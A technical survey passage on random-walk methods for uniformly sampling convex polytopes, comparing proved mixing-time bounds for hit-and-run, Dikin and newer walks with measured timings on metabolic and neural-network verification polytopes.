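In many dimensions, the same method gives an enormous M. For the largest ball inside a cube, M is about 6 with 5 inputs, 41 million with 20, and 10⁸⁸⁹ with 784. In the last case, no sampler could take a number of steps proportional to M, but log M is only about 2,000. It therefore matters whether a theorem's bound on the number of steps contains M or log M. A single starting point is not M-warm for any finite M, because it puts all the probability on a set with no volume.

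Samplers can reach a small M by annealing, which means moving through a sequence of distributions from one that is easy to sample to the uniform distribution, spaced so that each is a warm start for the next. These extra steps are needed mainly for the first nearly uniform point, because the walk then continues from a distribution with M close to 1.

Several theorems replace M with the chi-square divergence, a less strict measure. If q(x) is the walk's density divided by the uniform density, the divergence is the average of (q − 1)² over the polytope. It is at most M − 1 for an M-warm start. A divergence of 0.0004 guarantees that no region's probability is off by more than 0.01, the accuracy used in the earlier example.

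### The Poincaré constant and isotropic position

The Poincaré constant measures how elongated a polytope is. It is the smallest number C such that every smooth function f on the polytope satisfies

variance of f ≤ C × average of |∇f|²,

where ∇f is the gradient. If C is large, some function varies a lot over the whole polytope but changes slowly from place to place. Position along a long thin body is such a function. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere, so C is at least as large as the variance of a uniform point in any direction. In the triangle, the largest variance is 0.083 and C is 0.101. In the 100-by-1 rectangle of the previous section, they are 833 and 1,013.

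Isotropic position makes the variance 1 in every direction, so C is at least 1. How much larger it can be is an open problem. The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture of 1995 implies that C stays below a fixed constant in every dimension. Kook and Vempala use a bound of order log n that Klartag proved in 2023, and Zhang uses Letwin's newer bound of order √(log n). For 784 inputs, √(log n) is 2.6. Once a polytope is rounded to isotropic position, its shape therefore has almost no effect on bounds that depend on C.

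### The spectral gap

Unlike C, which describes only the polytope, the spectral gap λ describes a walk on it. Suppose the walk starts at a uniformly distributed point X and one step takes it to Y. Then λ is the smallest value, over all functions f, of half the average of (f(Y) − f(X))² divided by the variance of f. If λ is small, some f changes little in a step compared with its variation over the polytope, and a walk that starts where f is unusually high will stay there for a long time.

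For hit-and-run, each step multiplies the chi-square divergence by at most (1 − λ)². Getting from a divergence D to a smaller one E therefore takes at most

log(D/E) / (2λ)

steps. If λ were 0.01 for the triangle, a walk that starts in the largest circle, where D is 0.86, would reach 0.0004 in about 380 steps. The gap also limits the correlation between points that the walk visits N steps apart, which is at most (1 − λ)ᴺ for any function of the points.

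### Bottlenecks and the long cylinder

Earlier proofs for hit-and-run bounded the mixing time by looking for bottlenecks. For a set S with at most half the polytope's volume, the flow out of S is the probability that a uniformly distributed walker is in S and leaves it at the next step. The conductance Φ is the smallest ratio of this flow to S's share of the volume, over all choices of S. A walk that starts in a bottleneck, a set with little flow for its size, takes a long time to leave. A theorem by Lovász and Simonovits turns a lower bound on conductance into a mixing time of order log(M/ε)/Φ² from an M-warm start, where ε is the permitted error in the probability of any region. With a warm start, the proof can ignore very small sets, because the walk is unlikely to begin in one.

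The remaining task is to show that no bottleneck is severe. Zhang sets out the standard argument:

1. If two points are close together, the next step from one has a distribution that overlaps with the next step from the other. The permitted distance is about 1/√n times a local radius, the largest radius at which 63/64 of a ball around the point lies inside the body. It shrinks near the walls.
2. Take the points of S from which the walk rarely leaves S, and the points outside S from which it rarely enters. Steps from the first group hardly overlap with steps from the second, so the groups must be some distance apart.
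3. A convex body has no narrow waist. The region between two separated groups therefore has a volume that grows with their distance and with the size of the smaller group. An isoperimetric inequality, which compares the boundary of a set with its volume, makes this exact.
4. From every point of that region, the walk crosses the border of S with at least a fixed probability. The volume of the region thus gives a lower bound on the flow.

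A long cylinder shows why elongated bodies still take more steps to sample. Suppose its cross-section is a ball of radius 1 in n − 1 dimensions and its axis has length 2R. Most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so a typical point lies only about 1/n from the curved wall. From there, a line across the ball and parallel to the wall leaves the ball after about √(2/n). Most random directions are nearly parallel to the wall, so chords have a length of order 1/√n. A random direction has n components of similar size, so only about 1/√n of the chord's length runs along the axis. Each step therefore moves the walk about 1/n along the cylinder, forwards or backwards at random, and covering the whole length takes on the order of (nR)² steps.

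Conductance gives the same answer. If S is the left half of the cylinder, only walkers within about 1/n of the middle can cross, and they make up a share of order 1/(nR). Squaring the inverse of that share gives n²R². With n = 10 and R = 50, this is 250,000 steps, ignoring constants, compared with about 100 after rounding. Kook and Vempala cite this cylinder as the reason a general bound of order n²R² can't be improved.

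### Hit-and-run from 1999 to 2026

Here r and R are again the radii of an inner and an outer ball. According to Zhang, Lovász proved in 1999 that hit-and-run mixes from a 2-warm start in on the order of n²(R/r)² · log(2/ε)/ε² steps. Because of the factor 1/ε², reducing the error ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes more than a hundred times as many steps.

Lovász and Vempala improved this in 2006 to order n²(R/r)² log(M/ε) from an M-warm start. The same gain in accuracy now multiplies the number of steps by less than two. They also proved that hit-and-run mixes in polynomial time from any single interior point, the first such guarantee of any walk for all convex bodies. The proof counts steps from the distribution after the walk's first step. Its density is very high close to the starting point but bounded elsewhere, so one can set aside a small ball and treat the rest as a warm start. Banerjee, Bal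 and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*, give the resulting walk length as order n³(R/r)², up to logarithms. The extra factor of n appears because log M is roughly proportional to n after one step.

For a body in isotropic position, Lovász and Vempala's warm-start bound for hit-and-run was about n³ steps, while the ball walk already had a bound of about n². Chen and Eldan (journal version 2026) were the first to prove a bound of about n² for hit-and-run, but it contains the factor (M/ε)¹¹, which is 2 × 10²⁵ when M = 2 and ε = 0.01. Zhang traces part of this factor to a layer near the walls that the proof leaves out. The layer must get thinner as M/ε grows, which shortens the steps the proof can rely on.

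Two preprints of August 2026 removed that factor. Zhang's bound for isotropic bodies has order n² √(log n) log³(M/ε), and in the example log³(M/ε) is about 150. The proof follows the bottleneck argument and improves its third step. Lovász and Vempala had reduced the isoperimetric inequality to a single line segment through the body, and had to allow for the longest one. Zhang divides the body into a family of segments, each containing the same share of S as the body does, and averages over them. The bound then depends on the typical spread of the volume along a segment instead of the greatest length. Zhang's theorem assumes a warm start, so the 2006 result is still the relevant one for a walk from a single point.

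Kook and Vempala prove that, for every convex body that contains a ball of radius 1, the spectral gap of hit-and-run is at least a constant times

1 / (n²C).

The mixing time is then of order n²C log(D/E), where D and E are the starting and final divergences. This bound holds for bodies of every shape and contains only one logarithm of the starting distance. For the long cylinder, C is of order R², so the bound agrees with the calculation above. For the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, R² is n but C is only 0.41, so using C instead of R² lowers the bound from order n³ to order n². Starting from a single point still adds about one more factor of n.

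### How Kook and Vempala prove the gap

The proof doesn't look for bottlenecks. It is easiest to follow for coordinate hit-and-run. Let f be a function with mean zero, and let fᵢ(x) be the average of f over the chord through x parallel to axis i. Write ‖f‖² for the average of f² over the body. The numerator in the definition of the spectral gap is then

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f − fᵢ‖²,

and the task is to show that this cannot be much smaller than ‖f‖².

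1. Look for functions g₁, …, gₙ whose average is f, such that gᵢ averages to zero along every chord parallel to axis i. Since fᵢ is constant on each such chord, the product fᵢgᵢ also averages to zero. Therefore ‖f‖² equals (1/n) Σᵢ times the average of (f − fᵢ)gᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the gᵢ are not much larger than f, the differences f − fᵢ cannot all be small.
2. To construct the gᵢ, take a vector field u that is zero on the walls and has divergence f, which means that the derivatives ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ add up to f. Set gᵢ = n ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ. Integrating this along a chord gives the difference of uᵢ between its two ends, and uᵢ is zero at both.
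3. The size of the gᵢ depends on how gently u can vary. The Babuška–Aziz constant, which comes from the theory of partial differential equations, is the worst ratio of ‖∇u‖² to ‖f‖² when one always chooses the best u. A known theorem bounds it by 1 + 4C′, where C′ is an "improved" Poincaré constant. Its definition multiplies |∇f|² by the squared distance to the nearest wall.
4. Finally, C′ is at most of order n²C. Shrinking the body by a factor of 1 − 1/(2n) towards the centre of the unit ball keeps about 60% of the volume, and every remaining point is at least 1/(2n) from the walls. There the squared distance is at least 1/(4n²), which accounts for the n². A separate estimate compares the values of f in the full body with those in the shrunken one.

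The proof for hit-and-run with random directions replaces the gᵢ with a similar function for each direction. Averaging over all directions keeps these functions smaller than in the coordinate version and saves a factor of n.

Kook and Vempala disclose that GPT 5.6 Pro suggested a preliminary version of the main technique and proof under Kook's guided prompting, and that they then verified, streamlined and wrote the full proof. The argument is only a few pages of standard analysis, so specialists can check it quickly. Zhang's bound further supports the isotropic case because it comes from a different method.

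### Coordinate steps, in general and on a simplex

The same proof gives coordinate hit-and-run a spectral gap of at least a constant times 1/(n³C), which means about n³ steps in isotropic position. Kook and Vempala report a conjecture that no better general bound exists, though particular shapes can require far fewer steps.

The gap is exactly 1/n for any box, even a very thin one. If a function f depends only on the first input, a step redraws that input with probability 1/n and otherwise leaves f unchanged, so the ratio in the definition of the gap is 1/n. No other function gives a smaller ratio. The general theorem only guarantees a gap of order 1/n³ for a cube.

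The simplex is another favourable case, and a less obvious one because its inputs constrain each other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Walks*, a preprint of September 2026, prove that coordinate hit-and-run on it mixes in order

n(log n + log(1/ε))

steps from any starting distribution. For 20 inputs and ε = 0.01 the formula gives 152, compared with 8,000 for n³. It is close to the best possible rate, since an input that the walk has never picked still has its starting value, and picking every input at least once takes about n log n steps.

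The proof adds the unused amount x₀ = 1 − (x₁ + … + xₙ) as an extra coordinate. A step on input i then divides the sum xᵢ + x₀ between the two uniformly at random. At (0.2, 0.3) in the triangle, x₀ is 0.5, so a step on the first input redraws x₁ between 0 and 0.7. Physicists study the same rule as a model of heat conduction, in which neighbouring sites share their energy at random. In the sampler, each input exchanges only with x₀. The preprint shows that such a system mixes almost as fast as a single particle moving around in it.

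Exact samplers already exist for boxes and simplices, so these results save no computation on their own. They show that a general bound can overstate the number of steps by a factor of about n². But a walk can still need many steps on other polytopes, such as the narrow band of pairs in the previous section, where it needs over a thousand coordinate steps with only two inputs.

### In-and-Out

In-and-Out is a newer walk that, like the ball walk, only needs to check whether a given point lies in the polytope. Each step adds a small normally distributed displacement to the current point, which may carry it outside. The walk then draws points from a normal distribution around the new position until one falls inside the polytope, and moves there. *Quadratic mixing for the Lee–Sidford Dikin walk* (Lu, 2026) cites a bound on the expected number of membership checks of order Mn² times the largest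 variance, up to logarithms. In isotropic position this has the same dependence on n as hit-and-run. The guarantee is stronger because it limits the ratio between the walk's density and the uniform density more tightly than the usual measure does. But the number of checks is proportional to M, which Kook and Vempala state is unavoidable. In-and-Out therefore needs a very good start, from annealing or some other source, while hit-and-run can work from a poor one.

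### The proved cost of rounding

Bounds of order n² for hit-and-run, the ball walk and In-and-Out all assume a polytope in nearly isotropic position. Putting it in that position, called rounding, takes additional computation. Kook cites work by Jia, Laddha, Lee and Vempala that does this in less than mn^3.7 operations and then draws each sample in less than mn^2.26. With 784 inputs and 1,618 inequalities, these formulas give about 8 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10⁹, so rounding takes as much work as 15,000 samples. With 5 inputs, it takes as much as ten. The exponents rely on fast matrix multiplication, whose hidden constants are too large for ordinary use, but the comparison still shows roughly how many samples must be drawn before rounding becomes a small part of the total work.

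### Better weights for the Dikin walk

The step count of the Dikin walk, which needs no rounding, depends on how well the ellipsoid at a point x fills the space around x. In the weighted form of the walk, a step v has the squared length

Σᵢ wᵢ (aᵢ·v / sᵢ)²,

where sᵢ is the slack of inequality i and wᵢ its weight. The original walk sets every weight to 1.

If x + v and x − v both lie in the polytope, every fraction aᵢ·v/sᵢ is at most 1 in absolute value, so the squared length of the step v is at most the sum of the weights. If ν is the largest squared length of any such step, enlarging the ellipsoid by a factor of √ν makes it contain them all. Under suitable conditions on the weights, Chen and Kook prove a mixing time of order nν, up to logarithmic factors. When all weights equal 1, ν is at most m, which gives the bound of mn steps that Kannan and Narayanan proved for the original walk.

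Weights that are small where several inequalities restrict the same direction reduce ν. The Lewis weights, one such choice, add up to n however many inequalities describe the polytope. The Lee–Sidford metric raises them to a power slightly below 1 and multiplies by a logarithmic factor. In the earlier example of a square with each inequality written 32 times, the copies share their weight almost completely. The repetition therefore narrows the ellipse by a factor of only about 1.3 before the logarithmic factor is applied, compared with 5.7 for the original walk.

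Since ν is then about n, the obstacle to proving a mixing time of n² is the acceptance test. The test usually succeeds only if the squared length of a step is nearly the same measured from its end as from its beginning, which is hard to prove because Lewis weights change in a complicated way along the step. Earlier proofs therefore used smaller ellipsoids, multiplying the metric by a factor L, which shortens the steps by a factor of √L and multiplies ν by L. These proofs required L to be about √n, which raised the mixing time they could prove to n^2.5.

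| Result | Weights | Steps | n = 5, m = 40 | n = 784, m = 1,618 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and Narayanan, 2009 | all equal to 1 | mn | 200 | 1.27 million |
| Vaidya walk, 2017 | from a linear algebra formula | m^0.5 n^1.5 | 71 | 0.88 million |
| John walk, 2017 | from an optimisation problem | n^2.5 | 56 | 17.2 million |
| Kook, July 2026 | Lee–Sidford, L about n^0.25 | n^2.25 | 37 | 3.25 million |
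| Chen and Kook, August 2026 | Lee–Sidford, Lewis or John | n² | 25 | 0.61 million |

All five bounds assume a warm start and omit constants and logarithms. Kook proves a bound of about n^2.56 from a cold start. The last two columns show that the choice of weights matters most when there are many more inequalities than inputs. With 784 inputs and about twice as many inequalities, the original bound of mn is lower than n^2.5 and only about twice n^2.

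Kook reduced L to about n^0.25 by expanding the change in squared length to higher order than earlier work had. Chen and Kook then showed that the test doesn't have to succeed at every point of the polytope, only at most of them, which a simpler condition guarantees. A second theorem in the same preprint covers every point for a suitably scaled Lee–Sidford metric. Laddha, Lee and Vempala had announced the same n² bound in 2020, but they did not check that the current point lies in the ellipsoid around the proposal, and fixing this directly gives only n³.

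In October 2026, Lu published a preprint with a separate proof of the n² bound for the Lee–Sidford metric. According to the preprint, ChatGPT 5.6 Pro found the proof, and Lu verified it but has not yet polished the draft. Chen and Kook had already proved the n² bound, so it does not depend on Lu's preprint.

### A sampler with about m steps

Another preprint from October 2026, *Polytope Sampling at the Speed of Isoperimetry* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), drops the acceptance test. Its method needs about m iterations, up to logarithmic factors, with no warm start and no rounding. The method resembles In-and-Out, with random displacements that depend on the nearby walls.

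Each iteration has two parts. The forward part draws random numbers from an exponential distribution for every inequality, with mean 1/sᵢ, and uses them to form a weighted sum y of the rows of A. The backward part draws a new point x from the polytope with density proportional to

exp(y·x) × (s₁s₂ ⋯ sₘ)^τ,

where the slacks belong to the new point and τ is the number of exponential draws per inequality. A larger τ concentrates this density around the old point and makes the backward draw easier, but the number of iterations grows in proportion to τ. A simple implementation needs τ of about n and ends up no better than the original Dikin walk. The preprint first reduces τ to about √n and then to a logarithm.

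The forward draw is exact. The backward draw is approximate but accurate enough to need no correction, so the method avoids the short steps of the Dikin walk. When m is proportional to n, Gu and colleagues calculate that their total running time is lower than every earlier proved bound by a factor of at least n^(2/3). When m is far larger than n², the Dikin walk with Lee–Sidford weights needs fewer iterations. Gu and colleagues' running time also contains log³(m/ε), which is about 1,700 for m = 1,618 and ε = 0.01. So far, the evidence for their method is a theorem about its asymptotic running time.

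### Steps multiplied by cost per step

The table below combines these bounds with the computation per step from the previous section. It omits constant and logarithmic factors and assumes the ordinary method for matrix operations. The warm-start rows for hit-and-run and coordinate hit-and-run, and the row for a single starting point, assume isotropic position.

| Sampler and start | Steps | Operations per step | n = 5, m = 40 | n = 784, m = 1,618 |
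|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit-and-run, warm | n² | mn | 5,000 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Hit-and-run, one interior point | n³ | mn | 25,000 | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Coordinate hit-and-run, warm | n³ | m | 5,000 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Dikin walk, all weights 1, warm | mn | mn² | 200,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Dikin walk, Lee–Sidford, warm | n² | mn² | 25,000 | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Gu and colleagues, any start | m | mn² | 40,000 | 1.6 × 10¹² |

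The ball walk and In-and-Out have the same entries as hit-and-run when M is close to 1. Coordinate hit-and-run also has the same entry as hit-and-run, because its extra factor of n in steps cancels the saving per step. It needs less computation than hit-and-run on polytopes where it mixes faster than the general bound, such as boxes and simplices. Among the methods that need neither rounding nor a warm start, the newest has by far the lowest entry for 784 inputs. For 5 inputs, their entries are so close that the omitted constants could change the ranking.

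Those constants can be huge. Banerjee and colleagues write out the walk length that follows from the 2006 theorem for a start at distance d₀ from the nearest wall. For a single body it is

10¹¹ · n³ (R/r)² [log(2R/d₀) + 2 log(32/δ)].

The resulting density is within a factor of 1 ± δ/32 of uniform, except on a fraction δ/32 of the volume. For a five-dimensional cube with δ = 0.2 and a start at the centre, the formula gives 7 × 10¹⁴ steps, which would take 23 years per point at a million steps a second.

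Programs use far shorter walks. A volume-estimation tool that Banerjee and colleagues examined takes 1000n steps for n inputs, or 5,000 for five. They ran it on 26 unions of boxes of varying thinness, and its error tended to grow with R/r. The error exceeded the 20% target on some test instances, so a walk length that ignores the polytope's shape is not always enough.

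## Timing experiments: what sampling costs in practice

Programs use far shorter walks than the theorems require, so users judge the walks by statistics calculated from the sampled points. Published comparisons of samplers use the same statistics, because fast steps are of little use if the walk hardly moves.

### Effective sample size and agreement between chains

Successive points of a walk resemble each other, so T of them carry less information than T independent points. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent points that would be equally informative. For a function f on the polytope, let ρₖ be the correlation between the values of f at points k steps apart. The standard formula, as *Faster Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by learning leapfrog scale* gives it, is

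ESS = T / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)).

If the correlation shrinks by a tenth with every step, the correlations sum to 9 and the denominator in the effective sample size (ESS) is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, so 1,900 points are equivalent to 100 independent ones. Dividing the running time by the ESS gives the time per effective sample, which accounts for both how long a step takes and how far it moves.

The ESS depends on f. Programs usually calculate it for each variable separately, and it can be high for one variable and low for another. In verification, f is 1 on the counterexamples and 0 elsewhere, so nobody can estimate its ESS before the walk has found a counterexample.

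A second check compares several independent walks, or chains. The potential scale reduction factor (PSRF) is the square root of a ratio: the variance estimated from all chains together, divided by the average variance within a chain. If two long chains each have variance 1 but have means 0 and 2, the sample variance of the means is 2. The combined variance estimate is then about 1 + 2 = 3, so the PSRF is about √3, or 1.73. The PSRF is close to 1 when the chains agree, and a common threshold is 1.1.

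With hundreds of chains, each chain can be very short. *GPU-accelerated Bayesian inference for block-cave geometry recovery via muon tomography* (2026), a study of imaging underground mines with cosmic-ray particles, runs 256 chains on one graphics processor and keeps only the last point of each. The chains form 32 groups of eight. If the groups still differ, the chains have not yet moved away from their starting points.

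### What the checks can miss

Chains that all start at the Chebyshev centre can give similar results because none has moved far. Starting them in different parts of the polytope makes the comparison more informative. One way is to use linear programming to find the points where each variable is largest and smallest, then start the chains near those points, slightly inside the polytope.

Even well-spread chains reveal little about a small corner of the polytope. If the corner holds 1/10,000 of the volume, 1,000 independent uniform points have a 90% chance of missing it. Missing it barely changes the mean or variance of any variable, so the ESS and PSRF look the same whether or not the walk could reach it.

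Another test shrinks an n-dimensional polytope towards an interior point by a factor s. The smaller copy has sⁿ of the original volume, so a uniform point lies in it with probability sⁿ. In *PolytopeWalk*, a paper on a software library for polytope sampling, Sun and Chen (2024) applied this test to two polytopes from linear programming and found good agreement. But the test only checks distances from the chosen point, so points spread evenly over just the left half of a square pass it when the square shrinks towards its centre.

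### Four samplers on one metabolic network

*Sampling from the Solution Space and Metabolic Environments of Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* (Zafeiropoulos and Rios Garza, 2026) reports timings for four samplers on a model of a gut bacterium. The model has 1,068 reaction rates, and removing the equality constraints leaves a polytope with 179 dimensions. Two samplers, artificial centering hit-and-run and OptGP, come from COBRApy, a Python library for metabolic modelling. OptGP can use several processor cores. The other two, the billiard walk and multiphase Monte Carlo sampling, come from dingo, a Python package that shares code with Volesti. Multiphase Monte Carlo sampling alternates between sampling and rounding.

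The first three samplers returned 10,000 points each, and the highest effective sample size (ESS) among their runs was about 3,000. The multiphase sampler ran until it reached that ESS. The last column is the faster time divided by 3,000. For the first three samplers, this is a lower limit on the time per effective sample, because some of their runs had a smaller ESS.

| Sampler | Time with default solver | Time with Gurobi solver | Per effective sample |
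|---|---|---|---|
| Multiphase | 56 s | 55 s | about 18 ms |
| OptGP, four processes | 90 s | 80 s | at least 27 ms |
| Billiard walk | 169 s | 175 s | at least 56 ms |
| Artificial centering | 235 s | 182 s | at least 61 ms |

The samplers did not produce the same distribution. For the bacterium's growth rate, OptGP gave a normal distribution, while the billiard walk gave a narrower one. The largest possible growth rate is 85, and only the billiard walk found any points above 50. Uniform sampling from the polytope can give only one distribution of growth rates, so some of the samples were probably far from uniform. This weakens the comparison of times, since a high ESS is of little use if the walk has converged to the wrong distribution. In falsification, three of the four samplers would have missed an unsafe set defined as "growth above 50".

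Most published comparisons come from the developers of the winning sampler. Zafeiropoulos and Rios Garza, for instance, describe the multiphase algorithm as their own. *hopsy*, a paper on a Python package for comparing samplers, found no overall winner among three methods. A method that adapts its rounding during the run was the most efficient on a 16-dimensional polytope and on one model of the bacterium *E. coli*, while coordinate hit-and-run with rounding was best on another *E. coli* model.

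### Rounding, the first point and each further point

The total time includes preparing the polytope, reaching the first usable point, and producing further points. In one run of the multiphase sampler, the first phase recorded 3,600 points with an ESS of only 25 and a PSRF of 2.72. The software then used these points to round the polytope, and the second phase recorded 3,300 points with an ESS of 1,077 and a PSRF of 1.005. Rounding reduced the number of recorded points per effective sample from 144 to about 3.

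*A comparison of Monte Carlo sampling methods for metabolic network models* reports metabolic polytopes whose outer radius is up to 100,000 times their inner radius. According to *PolyRound*, which describes a program for rounding such polytopes, sampling converges within minutes on a rounded polytope but not in reasonable time on an unrounded one. *CHRR* (Haraldsdóttir, Cousins and colleagues, 2017) found that coordinate hit-and-run with rounding converged several times faster than artificial centering.

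Finding a starting point and rounding both involve linear programs, so the choice of solver affects the total time. For artificial centering, switching from the default solver to Gurobi saved 54 of 235 seconds. Unless the timings vary a lot between runs, linear programs took up at least a fifth of the original time.

Preparation can also fail. In Sun and Chen's tests, Volesti divided by zero when calculating the starting ball for three of five polytopes. A verifier that samples thousands of pieces needs a way to handle these failures.

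Mapping points back to the original variables also takes time, so the program in *Practical sampling of constraint-based models* does it only for the points it keeps. In the bacterium's model, mapping a point from 179 to 1,068 variables takes about 191,000 multiplications, while a coordinate step checks at most 2,136 inequalities, so mapping back every point would take far longer than the walk. If a neural network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, a program can avoid the mapping. Since x = c + Tz gives Wx = Wc + (WT)z, the program can calculate Wc and WT once, then compute the first layer directly from the rounded point z.

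### How sparse constraints change the ranking

Removing equalities from a polytope usually fills its constraint matrix with nonzero entries. Sun and Chen's library can instead keep the equalities and store only the nonzero entries. They compared the time per step, in milliseconds, for both forms on five polytopes from NetLib, a collection of linear programming problems.

| Polytope | Variables | Equalities | Hit-and-run, sparse | Dikin, sparse | Dikin, dense | Dikin, Volesti |
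|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adlittle | 138 | 56 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 2.29 | 7.32 |
| Lotfi | 366 | 153 | 0.08 | 2.07 | 33.39 | 460.37 |
| Sctap1 | 660 | 300 | 0.07 | 3.28 | 142.86 | 161.03 |
| Scagr25 | 671 | 471 | 0.16 | 1.37 | 16.65 | 496.88 |
| Qap8 | 1,632 | 912 | 0.63 | 14.51 | 374.70 | 802.35 |

Keeping the matrix sparse makes the Dikin walk between 4 and 44 times faster per step. Hit-and-run is still faster per step, so the sparse Dikin walk saves time only if it needs 9 to 47 times fewer steps, depending on the polytope. The Volesti times for Lotfi, Scagr25 and Qap8 may be unreliable because its starting calculation failed on these polytopes.

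Sun and Chen measured how many steps each walk takes per effective sample on simplices, cubes and Birkhoff polytopes (the sets of square nonnegative matrices whose rows and columns each sum to 1). Up to about 1,000 dimensions, this number grew more slowly with dimension for the Dikin and Vaidya walks than for hit-and-run and the ball walk. The Dikin walk's longer steps can therefore make up for its extra computation when there are many dimensions and the constraints are sparse.

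Verification polytopes have a different kind of sparsity, which favours coordinate hit-and-run. In the earlier image example with 784 pixels and 50 cuts, each pixel appears only in its own two limits and at most 50 cuts, so a coordinate step checks at most 52 of the 1,618 inequalities. A step in a random direction takes 41,000 multiplications, roughly 800 times as much arithmetic.

### Constrained Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

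Kook, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling with Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a Constrained Space*, replace straight steps, which nearby walls keep short in many dimensions, with curved paths. The new method treats the current point x as a particle with a random momentum v. For uniform sampling, the particle's energy is

H(x, v) = ½ vᵀM(x)⁻¹v + ½ log det M(x),

where M comes from the second derivatives of a barrier function, as in the Dikin walk. The particle's velocity is M(x)⁻¹v. Near a wall, M is large in the direction of the wall, so the particle slows down in that direction and its path can bend away. One iteration draws a new momentum from a normal distribution with covariance M(x), follows the motion for a while, and takes the end of the path as a proposal. Exact motion would keep the energy constant and leave the uniform distribution unchanged. A computer can only approximate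 it, so the method accepts the proposal with probability min{1, exp(H before − H after)}.

If the polytope has equalities, the method restricts the motion to directions that preserve them and uses a generalised inverse of M, which keeps the constraint matrix sparse. Each iteration requires a few factorisations of a sparse matrix, and for many of the matrices that Kook and colleagues tried, the work grew roughly as n^1.5. They report sampling in more than 100,000 dimensions and a 1,000-fold speedup on RECON3D, the largest published model of human metabolism, which Sun and Chen describe as a 13,543-dimensional polytope. These figures come from the method's developers, but they show what is possible when a polytope is large, sparse and thin. Such a complicated method is of little use for a control network with five inputs.

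### Many chains on a graphics processor

Graphics processors (GPUs) multiply large matrices quickly. *Novel Matrix Hit and Run for Sampling Polytopes and Its GPU Implementation* (Vazquez Corte and Montiel, 2021) therefore stores the current points of thousands of chains as columns of one matrix and their directions as columns of another. Multiplying A by these two matrices gives the slacks and the products aᵢ·d for all chains at once. Each chain is still ordinary hit-and-run and needs as many steps as before.

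The following speeds were measured on cubes, with the new program running on an Nvidia P100 GPU and the existing R package hitandrun running on a laptop processor.

| Inputs | Chains on the GPU | Steps per second, GPU | Steps per second, R package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 13.2 million | 931,000 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 4.4 million | 37,000 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 622,000 | 6,500 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 249,000 | 1,000 |

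The original table labels these figures samples per second, but they include every step of every chain. The comparison also mixes differences in hardware with differences in software. On a 250-dimensional simplex, the GPU program was 2.5 million times faster than the R package, mainly because the R package took only about one step per second.

Vazquez Corte and Montiel tested the walk for uniformity by mixing its points with exactly uniform points, connecting them all by the shortest possible network of lines, and counting the lines that joined points from different sources. Too few such lines would mean the two sets occupy different regions. With about n³ steps between kept points, 79 of 80 runs on cubes and simplices with 5 to 50 dimensions passed. The test doesn't show whether fewer steps would have been enough.

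Running more chains produces more points per second but does not shorten the wait for the first usable point, because each chain has to mix first. Adding more chains than the GPU can run at once slows all of them down.

### Two time budgets

The following budgets are calculated from the GPU speeds above, and nobody has timed these exact runs. The first is for a control network with five inputs and a polytope with 40 inequalities. The measured cube has only 10, so we assume a quarter of the speed measured on the cube, or 3.3 million steps per second. The second is for an image network with 784 inputs and a polytope with 1,618 inequalities. Interpolating between the speeds for 500 and 1,000 inputs gives about 330,000 steps per second.

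A rough estimate for coordinate hit-and-run on the image polytope is 5 million steps per second on one ordinary processor core, based on 52 inequalities per step and a billion simple operations per second. The table shows how long sampling 10,000 points would take at that speed for three possible numbers of steps per point.

| Steps per point | 5 inputs, GPU | 784 inputs, GPU | 784 inputs, coordinate steps on one core |
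|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.015 s | 24 s | 1.6 s |
| n² | 0.08 s | 5.2 hours | 20 minutes |
| n³ | 0.4 s | 169 days | 11 days |

Evaluating the networks takes much less time. Suppose the control network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, like the ACAS Xu networks. One evaluation takes 13,000 multiplications and about as many additions. A GPU that performs 10¹² operations per second, roughly a tenth of the P100's peak, evaluates 10,000 points in 0.26 milliseconds. Evaluating the same number of points on an image network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs takes about 5.4 milliseconds.

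For the control network, uniform sampling is therefore fast even with n³ steps per point. The laptop processor would need about five seconds for the same 10,000 points. Running the network on every step instead of every 125th also makes sense, because it adds only about 9% to the time. Rejection sampling is a serious alternative here, since it needs fewer draws per point than hit-and-run needs steps if the polytope fills more than 1/125 of its surrounding box.

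For the image network, the result depends almost entirely on how many steps the walk needs. With n² steps in random directions, one point takes 1.9 seconds, enough time for the GPU to evaluate the network about 3.5 million times. Coordinate steps look much better, especially if the cuts leave the polytope close to a box. On an exact box, about n log n steps are enough. For 784 inputs, that is 5,200 steps, which take about a millisecond. But cuts that leave a narrow diagonal band can make the coordinate walk very slow, and a program should check for this before relying on it. At 5 million coordinate steps per second, evaluating the network after every step would take longer than the walk itself, so the program should test only some of the points.

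Rejection sampling can also work for the image network when there are few cuts. If every cut halves the remaining volume, about one draw in 524,000 lands inside the polytope after 19 cuts, so rejection sampling needs fewer draws per point than the 615,000 steps of an n² walk. After 50 such cuts, about one draw in 10¹⁵ lands inside.

### Measured speed and the proved bounds

Random walks often need fewer steps in practice than the proved bounds. *Approximate Integer Solution Counts over Linear Arithmetic Constraints* (2023) contrasts proved bounds of n² to n³ steps with numerical studies in which n steps were enough for nearly uniform points in polytopes with dozens of dimensions. The paper's program uses n coordinate steps.

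Coordinate hit-and-run has a better record in experiments than in theory. Ge and colleagues found it faster and more accurate than random-direction hit-and-run. *A practical algorithm for volume estimation based on billiard trajectories* (2019) credits Emiris and Fisikopoulos with showing the importance of coordinate steps through their program, the first practical one for computing volumes in high dimensions. *Oracle-based Uniform Sampling from Convex Bodies* (2025) notes that coordinate steps mix faster in some experiments despite their weaker proved bounds.

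Part of this gap exists because a theorem covers the worst polytope and every region inside it, while an experiment usually checks a few averages on a few shapes. A walk of n steps may be long enough to estimate a volume but still sample a small corner, where a counterexample might be, with the wrong probability.

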